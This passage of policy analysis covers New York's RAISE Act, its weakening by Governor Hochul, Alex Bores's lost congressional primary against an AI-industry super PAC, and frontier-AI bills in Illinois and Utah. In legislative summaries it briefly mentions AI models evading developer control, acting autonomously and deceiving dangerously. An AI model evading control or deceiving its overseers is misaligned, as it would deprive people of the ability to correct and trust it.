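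Bores and Gounardes were attacking their opponents' money before Leading the Future, the super PAC network, named Bores as its first target in November. They could easily go after the other side's motives because their opponents in New York had mostly left their beliefs alone. Those opponents ran advertisements warning that overregulation could wipe out thousands of technology jobs, and Chamber of Progress told Hochul that the bill showed no "demonstrated urgency".

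Bores and Gounardes, like Wiener, had endorsements. Hinton, labour groups, academics, some start-ups and some investors backed the bill. The sponsors' side also cited a poll in which 84 per cent of New Yorkers supported it, though the disputed polls on SB 1047 are a reason to treat that number with care. Their support in the legislature was more useful. Bores wrote that most Republicans and nearly every Democrat there had voted for the bill, and two Republican senators, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, had sponsored it.

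### Loss of control, but not extinction

The New York sponsors mentioned loss of control more readily than Wiener did. In his opinion article, Bores listed "loss of human control over autonomous systems" with engineered pandemics and cyberattacks as harms that the AI companies acknowledged. In its press releases, Gounardes's office repeatedly quoted the International AI Safety Report, by an international panel of experts, on the danger of "society losing control over general-purpose AI". In the June release, the office also referred to "catastrophic risks to humanity".

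But the sponsors qualified each mention. Bores attributed the fear to the companies, and the evidence he then gave in his article was all about pathogens and hacking. The June release blamed the risk to humanity on AI "in the wrong hands", which again makes human criminals the threat. Neither sponsor mentioned extinction in these statements, and Bores didn't bring it up with City & State or Tech Brew either. He discussed it openly the next year, during his campaign for Congress.

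Like SB 1047, the RAISE Act covered disasters in which an AI model acted criminally and largely on its own. Labenz called this "automated crime". Bores said he had never used the phrase but thought he would from then on, and the sponsors' press releases soon described the bill as protection against "automated crime" and "automated criminal activity". Wiener had not mentioned the equivalent clause in his letters. Bores and Gounardes told the public about theirs, but in softer words that bring to mind phone fraud more than an AI that has escaped its makers.

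The sponsors' statements about cyberattacks did not match the bill well. Bores told Labenz that it did not require companies to consider the risk of cyberattacks, and that "maybe that ship has sailed". Yet both of the summer's joint statements listed "devastating cyberattacks" first among the dangers, and his article used attacks on infrastructure as an example. The bill would have covered a billion-dollar attack that a model carried out largely by itself, but not one in which human hackers used a model as a tool.

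The bill became more explicit about loss of control as it became weaker in other ways. The version introduced in March did not require developers to test for it, but the one that passed in June required them to describe how they tested whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user".

### The pressure on Hochul

The bill reached the governor after a long and expensive campaign. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in the state that year and spent over $100,000 more on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other bills. Google showed the network's advertisements on the RAISE Act more than six million times. One contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", including recruiting people to champion "responsible AI". Alphabet and Meta also concentrated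 their spending on bills of this kind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

On Tuesday 9 December Hochul sent the sponsors her proposed changes, which replaced the whole bill with California's law. David Dayen of The American Prospect, one of the first to report this, wrote that it began ten days of negotiation. Legislative leaders thought the new text too weak to accept, and Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) described a stalemate. The deadline favored Hochul, because the bill would have died without a formal veto if she had done nothing by the end of the year, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains.

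Dayen noted that the investor Ron Conway and Tech:NYC, the local industry association, had recently held fundraisers for Governor Kathy Hochul. Supporters of SB 1047 had blamed Conway for Newsom's veto of that bill. The super PAC Leading the Future, which released its first advertisement against Bores that same week, also gave to Hochul's re-election campaign, according to San Francisco Public Press. The journalist Issie Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, quoted a source who had seen the changes and suspected that the super PAC had "scared her".

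Hochul received money from both sides. Bores had held a fundraiser for her that brought in $250,000, and Dayen's sources suspected that she had let the bill sit on her desk to collect donations from both camps. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on her decisions, and the public record cannot settle whether they did.

Accounts also differ on how closely Hochul followed the industry's wishes. Dayen wrote that Tech:NYC had asked for something closer to California's law and that Hochul's text met that request. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language, so the governor went further than the group wanted. Both accounts rely on anonymous people, some of whom were plainly unhappy with her.

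Hochul's public reason was consistency. When she signed the bill on 19 December, she said it built on California's framework and created a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Her argument had some force because President Trump had signed an order a week earlier aimed at overriding state AI laws, and he and the industry both complained of a patchwork of rules. That complaint was harder to make against two large states with nearly the same law. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment for that reason.

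Consistency cannot justify everything she cut, though, because New York could have kept a ban on releasing dangerous models without forcing any company to write a second safety plan. One of Lapowsky's sources argued that copying SB 53 exactly would differ little from vetoing the bill, since the companies already had to obey that law in California. The main change would have been that New York's attorney general could fine them too.

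### Three versions of the bill

The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Gounardes introduced it, with the Senate's June text and its replacement text, which contains the amendments the sponsors agreed on with Hochul.

| | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed, June 2025 | As signed, with the agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
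| Smaller models trained with a frontier model's help | Covered | Covered if they cost over $5 million to train | No special rule |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | The same ban | No ban; developers must follow their own framework |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None, but developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | None | None |
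| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, if an event shows increased risk | The same | Within 72 hours, but mostly for events that have already caused harm |
| Loss of control | Developers report escapes and unrequested autonomous behaviour | Developers must also test whether a model could evade control | Evading control counts as a catastrophic risk |
| Maximum fine | 5 per cent of the computing cost of all the developer's frontier models, then 15 per cent | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

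For a company that had spent $1 billion training frontier models, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $50 million in March to $10 million in June and $1 million in December.

Changing the test from spending to revenue exempts some serious developers from parts of the law. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which is thought to train large models but has no revenue. The June text would have covered such a company in full. Under the final law, it must publish basic facts about any frontier model it releases and report critical incidents, but it needs no safety framework and the clause on fines doesn't apply to it.

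The sponsors presented the 72-hour reporting deadline as one of their main gains, since California allows 15 days. But the final law applies it to a much shorter list of events than the June text did. That version would have required developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights within three days if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The final law, like California's, requires a report only once the theft has led to death or injury. Both laws still require developers to report dangerous deception by a model even when nobody has been hurt.

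The more valuable gain may be the new office in the Department of Financial Services, New York's regulator of banks and insurers. It will collect the reports, publish a review every year from 2028 and recommend changes to the law, and large developers will pay for it. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors' press release, says that the office can also issue regulations. Wiener, by contrast, had removed the power of California's attorney general to update the definition of who is covered.

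Large developers must also file a statement with the office every two years, naming their owners and a contact, before they may operate a frontier model in the state. This is registration rather than licensing, because the office doesn't judge whether the model is safe. The filing requirement goes beyond SB 53, as do the higher fine for repeat violations and the duty to describe safety practices "in detail".

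On 19 December Hochul signed the June text, including its ban on releasing dangerous frontier models, in return for the promise of amendments. The legislature introduced the amendments on 6 January and finished passing them on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, and she signed them on 27 March. The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it, so the ban seems to have been in force, on paper, for about a week.

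### The sponsors' verdicts

On the day of the signing, both sponsors claimed victory over the industry. Gounardes said that "Big tech oligarchs" were content to put profits before safety, and that the law made clear safety and innovation need not conflict. In a press release from Hochul's office, which Axios quoted, Bores said, "We defeated last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill." The sponsors' press release listed everything New York's law required that California's did not, but it did not mention that the release ban, which Bores had defended since the spring, had been dropped.

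They also blamed the companies rather than Governor Hochul, who had made the cuts. This was prudent because the amendments had yet to pass, Hochul was running for re-election, and a legislator who wants more bills signed gains little by calling the governor weak.

By May 2026 Bores was speaking more frankly about the changes from the governor's office. In an interview for the New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026), he said they "did significantly water down the bill". He said the result was weaker than the bill the legislature had passed and "weaker still than versions that I proposed earlier". When a journalist asked whether Hochul had been afraid of the industry's money, he said that was a question for the governor.

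Bores still called the RAISE Act the strongest AI safety law in the country, adding, "I'm embarrassed by that fact on behalf of the country." He described the law as not going far enough, which is consistent with how he had presented the bill in the spring of 2025, as a floor. Wiener had described SB 53 more grandly once it became law.

His claim to have the strongest law is fair on reporting, fines and oversight, where New York requires at least as much as California in nearly every respect. It isn't true of whistleblowers, because SB 53 protects at least the employees responsible for safety, while the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, although Bores had called that part of his bill "sort of the 1 part everyone agrees on".

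## November 2025 to June 2026: Bores confronts the funders and speaks of extinction

Bores entered the race for Congress in October 2025, while the RAISE Act was waiting for Hochul's decision. He was running to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from New York's 12th district, in the middle of Manhattan. The district votes so heavily Democratic that the party's primary, on 23 June 2026, would in practice choose the winner. Several of Bores's rivals were better known or better connected. Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, was a former aide to Nadler and won his endorsement. Jack Schlossberg is a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway was a prominent critic of President Trump.

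On 17 November Leading the Future announced that Bores was its first target. Its heads were Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant, and Josh Vlasto, a former chief of staff to a Democratic governor of New York. They accused Bores of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" (Bellan, 2025, *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*). They said that laws like his would create a patchwork of state rules and help China win the race for AI leadership, and that Congress should set one national standard.

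Vlasto soon used the label himself. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) quoted a January statement in which he said Bores wrote laws "to appease his ideologically motivated doomer supporters". Two months later he called Bores "part of this 'doomer' ecosystem", according to Scola's *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). Wiener had faced the same accusation about his donors in 2024, and Vlasto aimed it at the people around Bores more than at his bill.

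### Thanking the super PAC

On the day of the announcement, Bores told journalists in Washington that he appreciated "how straightforward they're being about it". He said that when the group announced it would spend millions because he might regulate Big Tech, he just forwarded the message to his constituents. He told WIRED he wanted to thank the group "for their partnership" in drawing attention to the issue. Common Dreams quoted him saying that if the funders feared regulation by people who understood their business, "they are telling on themselves". He then used the threat in a fundraising appeal, according to Particle's *AI-Backed Super PAC Targets N.Y. Lawmaker Behind RAISE Act in First Move*.

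He admitted to Scola that the announcement had rattled him at first. But he was one of several little-known candidates in a crowded race, and he thought a threat from billionaires would make him stand out.

In 2024 Wiener told interviewers that he was not a doomer. Bores neither accepted nor denied the label, and instead talked about who was paying to spread it. Voters could follow this reply without having a view on superintelligence, and they could check the donors' names. But who funded the attacks is weak evidence of whether the RAISE Act was a good law, since a company will spend money to stop a bad law as readily as a good one.

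### The prisoner in the orange jumpsuit

The network's first advertisement, a 42-second spot in December, attacked the RAISE Act as a "chaotic patchwork" that would crush innovation and cost jobs. It showed a news story reporting that "proponents of effective altruism" had attended a fundraiser Bores co-hosted for Governor Hochul, followed by an image of Sam Bankman-Fried in prison. Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive, was a major funder of effective altruist causes until his company collapsed, and he is serving a sentence for fraud. "I think I put him in an orange jumpsuit," Vlasto told Scola. The advertisement asked whether Bankman-Fried and Bores should be shaping AI safety for children.

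Think Big, the network's Democratic affiliate, alleged in a later mailer that Bankman-Fried's political network had given Bores $100,000, according to TodayOnChain. Federal law limits each donor to $3,500 for a primary, so no single person could legally have given that much to his congressional campaign.

Vlasto was right that people who worry about AI catastrophe were paying for much of Bores's campaign, though putting Bores beside a convicted fraudster was a smear. In the last quarter of 2025 Bores raised about $420,000 from donors affiliated with AI safety groups and another $364,000 from employees of the major AI companies. His campaign raised $2.2 million that year, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan*. The safety donors supplied about a fifth of that total, and the two groups together more than a third. By February 2026 only 12 per cent of his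 contributions had come from inside the district.

Some of his supporters backed him for the reason Vlasto implied. One commenter on *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, praised him for showing "any care at all about existential risk from AI". Bores told Scola that many people in the industry wanted reasonable regulation. That explains the donations from AI companies' staff better than it explains those from safety groups, whose concerns often go well beyond what the RAISE Act requires.

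### Palantir

During the winter, Bores had predicted that the network would soon change the subject, because polls showed that the public favoured AI safety rules. "I'm sure they won't come after me on AI," he said. The second advertisement, six weeks after the first, was about his old job and said he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration agency. ICE raids were leading the news at the time, and agents had recently killed people in Minneapolis.

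Bores helped lead Palantir's work with the federal government during his last year and a half at the company, which he left in 2019. Palantir had a contract with ICE during that period. Bores said he never worked on it, that he had refused to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract he did handle, and that he left because of the company's work for ICE. City & State noted that the controversy over that work began well before he left.

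In January Bores's campaign sent a cease-and-desist letter to Think Big and to the television stations, accusing the group of "false and defamatory statements". Think Big did not back down, and Vlasto demanded that Bores disclose everything he had done at Palantir. The public record supports Bores on the narrow point, because it shows that he worked for a company that served ICE but not that he built anything for the agency. Many Manhattan Democrats would have disliked either, though.

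Bores had a better reply on hypocrisy, because Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale backed Leading the Future. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican affiliate, not to Think Big. Vlasto was drawing a fine distinction, and he conceded that the same network was taking a Palantir founder's money while attacking a former Palantir employee for working there.

Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on the advertisement about the RAISE Act. It initially spent $326,000 on the one about Palantir, and the network's spending on that attack soon reached $1 million. Vlasto told Scola, "we're going to run the campaign that's most effective." These professional campaigners called Bores a doomer when speaking to reporters, but they evidently thought that his voters cared more about immigration raids.

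The word did reach some voters by mail. The campaign mocked these mailers in a message that a supporter reprinted in *Consider supporting Alex Bores*. It said the super PAC was sending the grievances of "tech Twitter" on glossy paper to "people who have never heard the word 'doomer'", and paying to test phrases like "effective accelerationism" on Upper East Side Democrats. By joking about the label as jargon, the campaign avoided discussing whether it was true. The joke would have worked less well in Sacramento, where lobbyists could explain the charge against Wiener to legislators.

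The same post accuses the network of helping to run an account called "Jonathan Doomer", which posed as a violent AI safety extremist. The accusation comes from a committed supporter shortly before an election, and it isn't needed to explain why Leading the Future opposes Bores.

### What the funders stood to gain

Bores told NOTUS, for *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, that the funders wanted "unbridled control" over work, education, utility bills and the climate. He said $100 million was a wild sum to spend on elections, but that for them it was a venture capital investment whose "returns could be trillions".

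This account of their incentives is plausible. A frontier developer that expects to earn hundreds of billions of dollars would lose far more from a delayed release than from a few million dollars of advertising. But the RAISE Act posed no risk on that scale. After Hochul's amendments, it banned no releases, and its largest fine was $3 million. The spending makes more sense as an attempt to prevent stricter laws.

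Adam Billen of Encode AI told Scola he thought the network mainly wanted to "scare other legislators into submission". In his view, they would learn from the advertisement about the RAISE Act what would get them into trouble, and from the one about Palantir how bad the trouble would be. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, broadly agreed, although his trade group had opposed both SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. He said such spending was partly about "sending a signal to other politicians" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

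Lasher's record supports this reading. He also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, but the network campaigned only against Bores, who wrote it.

Bores made a weaker argument in May 2026 to the New York Editorial Board, a group of journalists who interviewed the candidates. He said that the funders wanted no regulation "whatsoever", and that if they truly wanted a national framework they would support him, because his platform included one. But a national framework can be strict or nearly empty, so the funders could want one without wanting his. Bores also said that states should in most cases be free to pass stronger rules than the federal government's, which would allow the patchwork of state laws that Leading the Future objected to. The network told the Associated Press that it supported AI regulation led by Congress (Brown,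 Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). It may have meant a weak law, but Bores's argument doesn't show that.

A week before the vote he published an article titled *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (Bores, 2026). He recalled Franklin Roosevelt's 1936 speech welcoming the hatred of "economic royalists", and called the super PAC's spending "in its way, a credential". He wrote that if he won, other politicians would see that they could withstand such an attack, and that if he lost, a chill would spread to every statehouse and congressional office.

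The article mentions children's brains, jobs and the environment. It describes the RAISE Act as a law about disclosing safety protocols and reporting misuse. It does not mention extinction or loss of control, although Bores had discussed extinction openly five weeks earlier.

### "High enough"

On 7 May Ben Smith, a journalist on the Editorial Board, asked Bores for his p(doom). Bores replied that it was "high enough that it should be a real concern of the federal government". Smith suggested 5 or 10 per cent. Bores would not give a number, but said that people argued about whether it was 5, 10, 50 or 90 per cent. If the chance of human extinction was "measurable in percentage points", he said, the government should be acting on it. He added that the median AI researcher put the risk at 10 per cent. Smith asked whether that was reasonable, and Bores said, "I think so."

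When Wiener was asked the same question in 2024, he cited someone else's figure and then said that he was not focused on doomsday. Bores also cited someone else's figure, but he accepted its implications and gave extinction as a reason for the government to act, which makes him the clearer example of avowal.

Most disputes about AI risk stall because one person puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent, another puts it at 60, and neither can prove it. Bores avoided this by proposing a threshold for government action that both estimates exceed. Governments spend heavily on much smaller dangers, so people who accept a 2 per cent chance that everyone dies can hardly say it is none of the government's business. Only someone who puts the risk at a small fraction of 1 per cent, or thinks no honest estimate is possible, can reject his conclusion.

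In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record of predicting world events, gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100. The specialists in the tournament gave it 3 per cent. A sceptic could use the lower figure to reject Bores's premise that the risk is measurable in percentage points, though 0.38 per cent is still about one chance in 260, which is high for an event that would kill everybody.

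The argument also leaves open what the government should do. Smith asked whether Bores shared the view of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that governments should therefore stop it. Bores said that he had read the book with interest but had "some disagreements on the exact calculations". The difference matters more than that phrase suggests, because if the probability of extinction is close to 100 per cent, independent testing and incident reports are useless and a worldwide halt is the only sensible policy. At 10 per cent, a government might reasonably test the models, watch for warning signs and keep the benefits in the meantime.

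Bores's platform fits the lower figure. It called for independent safety testing of powerful models, a federal requirement similar to the audits he had lost in Albany. It also proposed coordinating with allies on standards to prevent an arms race. The 43-point plan also covered children's safety, deepfakes, data centres and an "AI dividend" paid for by taxes on large AI companies.

When another of the journalists, Juan Manuel Benítez, said Bores was trying to instil fear, Bores denied it. He said he used AI all the time and was excited about what it might do for people with autoimmune diseases, such as his mother, who has multiple sclerosis. A few minutes later he warned that without new laws AI might remain under the control of five billionaires, "insofar as they still have control, which is a whole other question". He raised the fear of losing control of AI as an aside to his complaint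 about money, where a listener could easily miss it.

### Where the 10 per cent comes from

Bores did not name the poll, but his figure matches one answer in the largest survey on the subject, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15 per cent of those they contacted.

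Survey respondents gave a median probability of 5 per cent that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was also 5 per cent when the question was limited to the next 100 years, and 10 per cent when it was about the same outcomes resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI.

Bores chose the highest of the three medians and shortened "extinction or disempowerment" to "extinction". More accurately, the typical researcher puts the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording.

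The results also give reason for caution about the numbers. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined, yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave the higher median. Different people answered each version of the question, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but as a group they were expressing a level of worry rather than calculating probabilities. AI researchers also have no verifiable record of forecasting extinction.

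None of this weakens Bores's argument much, because 5 per cent is still far enough above his threshold. But he could have made the same case with the accurate figure, and critics would have had nothing to correct.

### The 80 per cent in the middle

Bores also told the journalists that the debate had three sides. He said about 10 per cent of Americans wanted to pretend that AI did not exist and "put the genie back in the bottle", while another 10 per cent, whom Leading the Future represented, wanted to "let it rip". He counted himself among the remaining 80 per cent, who saw both benefits and harms and thought the public should have a say.

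Wiener had made a similar argument the previous October, when he said that most people stood between effective altruists and accelerationists. But his version put people who fear extinction at one of the extremes. Bores put people who reject AI altogether there instead, so he could be part of the sensible majority while considering 10 per cent a reasonable estimate of the risk of extinction.

In a 2025 Gallup poll reported by NOTUS, 80 per cent of Americans favoured AI safety even if it slowed development. The remaining 20 per cent includes both people who put speed first and people with no opinion, so Bores's figure for the "let it rip" side is plausible.

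His other 10 per cent is harder to confirm. Gallup's question does not separate people who want companies to publish a safety plan from people who want them to stop building AI, because both would choose safety over speed. Rogelberg reports that 57 per cent of voters in a March 2026 NBC News poll said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and some of them may want far more than a say. Bores himself co-sponsored a one-year ban on new data centres in New York, which the legislature passed in June, and the AI industry might fairly have called that an attempt to put the genie back in the bottle.

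Agreeing with Bores did not lead people to vote on AI. Blue Rose Research, Democratic pollster David Shor's firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue, but it still ranked 29th.

The polls do not show whether voters punish a candidate who talks about extinction. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, a 2025 paper by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, addresses the related worry that such talk draws attention away from present harms. In their experiment, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more concerned about them, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried participants more than catastrophic risks did.

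This is evidence against the worry Lofgren raised about SB 1047, that talk of existential risk crowds out attention to existing harms. It may also explain why Bores's article before the vote was about jobs and children. But the experiment did not include candidates. A voter might share a politician's concern about extinction and still think him odd for raising it, or prefer a candidate who talks about rent.

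### The result and the money

Lasher won the primary with 39.1 per cent of the vote to Bores's 35.0, according to the Associated Press count in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. The Information put the margin at about 5,000 votes. Schlossberg came a distant third.

Outside groups had spent $19.26 million to support Bores and $8.15 million to oppose him, according to federal election filings that AInauten cites. The $27.41 million total was unusually large for a primary for one House seat. Groups supporting him had spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future.

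Much of the support came from groups with ties to Anthropic. In February the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit set up by two former members of Congress to counter Leading the Future, and an affiliated super PAC then backed Bores. Anthropic said that its donation could not pay for federal election activity. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. Bores also had support from outside the AI industry, including a super PAC funded by teachers' and professors' unions and the Working Families Party, a progressive party in New York.

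Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, contributed $10 million to help Lasher, according to Rogelberg. Spending for Bores exceeded spending against him by about $11 million, roughly the amount Bloomberg gave. This is a crude comparison, but these figures do not show that Bores lost because the AI industry outspent his supporters.

### Whether the attack worked

Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores, and he lost. A legislator who later remembers only those two facts may decide to leave AI alone. The New Republic reported fears that politicians would become more reluctant to regulate AI, and an article in Common Dreams said the network's approach "may be working". During the campaign, Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator who works on technology, had told Scola that she and colleagues in other states were watching the race. "We're all pretty nervous," she said.

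Bores had done much to encourage this interpretation. He told the journalists in May that if he lost, every member of Congress would conclude that regulating AI ended careers, and he repeated the warning in his article in June. The warning was a good reason to vote for him, but it also made it harder for his allies to argue afterwards that his defeat meant little.

In April, a supporter of Bores posted *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. He thought the attacks had helped Bores by bringing him favourable coverage, and he had raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20 to 30 per cent. But he also thought that Bores would probably lose, and that Leading the Future could then take the credit whether or not it had changed the result.

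Bores's allies said the attack had made him a contender. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was now general counsel of Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He said the backlash had carried Bores to "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". In May, Alyssa Cass, a spokeswoman for Bores, had said in *AI tried to bury this politician* (Nguyen, 2026) that the campaign had expected to work hard to make voters care about AI, but then the super PAC "started doing that work for us". Journalists across the country had written about Bores before he bought his first advertisement on 11 May.

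The super PAC's attacks probably helped Bores. A billionaires' vendetta against him made a better story than his platform, and no other candidate had one. But a little-known candidate with money and a good résumé often rises from single digits as voters start paying attention, so the super PAC did not cause all of his gain. The campaign also cited internal polling in which voters who had received negative information about Bores were more likely to support him. But people who notice political mail tend to follow politics, and they may have liked him for other reasons. Campaigns also choose which of their private polls to describe to reporters.

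By late April Leading the Future had spent about $2.5 million, and an Emerson College poll in May put Bores only two points behind Lasher. The network spent more than two-thirds of its money after late April, and Bores lost by four points. The early attacks may have made him famous and the later ones may have hurt him. But the two-point difference between the poll and the result is well within ordinary polling error, and most of the money on his own side also arrived late.

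That money weakened Bores's main argument. He had presented himself as the candidate AI billionaires feared, but by May other people with AI fortunes were spending more to elect him than Leading the Future was spending to stop him. Vlasto told Nguyen that Bores was "bought and sold by Anthropic" and its investors, and that anyone who thought supporting him meant taking on billionaires should do a quick search.

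Smith put the same point to Bores in May. Bores replied that Leading the Future had come first, with a promise to spend at least $10 million, and that others had stepped in to "equalize". He also said that employees of almost all the AI companies supported him. He was right about the order, since Public First Action did not exist until Leading the Future had launched. But by the end his supporters had done far more than equalise. In his article of 16 June he wrote that "the only answer to organized money is organized people". Brown and colleagues reported the next day that groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million on his behalf, which the article did not mention.

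The RAISE Act applies to both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Bores's platform would have added independent tests of both companies' models, so Anthropic's support did not show that it controlled him. Still, a sponsor who responds to the doomer label by asking who pays for it invites the same question about his own backers. Wiener had mostly avoided this kind of reply, so he had less to explain when Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

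In his election-night victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," and promised to protect children, jobs and the environment. Rogelberg reported that Lasher intended to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation as Bores. He also supported a pause in building data centres.

Both leading candidates had sponsored the RAISE Act, so voters could not choose between a supporter and an opponent of it. They also had plenty of other reasons to prefer Nadler's chosen successor. The result is therefore poor evidence that the doomer label works on voters, or that talking about extinction is safe.

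Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat. When Axios asked about it, Vlasto said only that the organisation would continue to back candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the result. It may also have had little to celebrate, because it had spent $8 million and the winner was another sponsor of the RAISE Act. Kovacevich thought that Public First Action, on the other side, had also missed its goal of being able to say that it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

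## 2025 and 2026: sponsors in other states and in Congress

Thirteen days after Bores lost his primary, Governor JB Pritzker signed a frontier AI law in Illinois, the third in the country. Its sponsors, Representative Daniel Didech and Senator Mary Edly-Allen, were Democrats like Wiener and Bores, but they met much less resistance. The bill passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to MeriTalk. Republican sponsors elsewhere had a harder time because their opponents included a Republican White House.

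### Illinois keeps its audits

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, takes most of its definitions and thresholds from the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk and must report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The 72-hour deadline and the maximum fines match New York's.

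Illinois added an annual independent audit, which Wiener and Bores had both wanted and lost. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Auditors will check only whether a company follows its own framework. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped to shape the bill, told Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that a company could follow its framework, satisfy the auditor and still release something risky.

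Ninia Linero, representing the trade group TechNet, objected to the audits, telling a committee in May that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. Accountants can check a company's books against settled rules, but nobody has written comparable rules for frontier models. The objection is weaker against an audit that only checks whether a company did what it promised, although vague promises are hard to audit too.

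Linero was criticising the text, and nobody seems to have called either sponsor a doomer. Didech still responded to the charge of science fiction. At the signing he said, "We have already seen the first AI-inspired mass shooting," and added that attackers had used AI against a municipal water and drainage utility. He also alluded to Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had considered too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public.

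Wiener conceded in May 2024 that no existing model had hazardous abilities, and his later evidence was mostly expert opinion. Two years later, Didech could cite actual events. His shooting example is the weakest, since few shootings approach the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and a chatbot encouraging a gunman is very different from one designing a nerve agent. Mythos is his strongest example, because a company gives up money when it holds back its own product.

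Edly-Allen called the law a safeguard against "a preventable catastrophe" and said it was "not about stopping innovation", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. At the signing, she joked that if you teach AI to fish, "it might just empty the whole river trying to figure out how." The joke describes a central worry of AI safety researchers, that a system will pursue its goal and disregard everything else people care about. Wiener's examples, unlike hers, almost always involved a criminal. She and Didech both later signed a joint letter asking AI companies to slow down together.

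The sponsors had support that Wiener lacked in 2024. Anthropic was the first AI company to back the bill. OpenAI also backed it, though it had opposed SB 1047, arguing that such rules were a federal matter. In April OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a state Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could together "help create a de facto national direction of travel". By then large developers had to follow California's law and were preparing for New York's, so a third version would add few new requirements apart from the audits.

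Pritzker probably mattered more. Newsom's and Hochul's offices had negotiated weaker bills, but Pritzker attacked his bill's opponents himself, so its sponsors did not need to confront anyone. He said that many in Congress were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation".

### Utah: a Republican against the White House

Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the Utah House, had worked in sales at Google, where he managed a team that helped companies adopt its early AI model. In January 2026 he introduced HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. The bill was close to California's SB 53 and covered the same large developers, but gave whistleblowers broader protection. It also required those developers to have a child protection plan for any chatbot with at least a million monthly users that minors were likely to access.

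Fiefia told a House committee that he had already removed a mandatory audit and a set of standards for safety protocols from the bill. He presented the rest as light-touch by listing what it left out: "No content mandates, no government pre-approval, no micromanaging algorithms" (Cabrera, 2026, *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children*). The committee approved the bill unanimously on 27 January.

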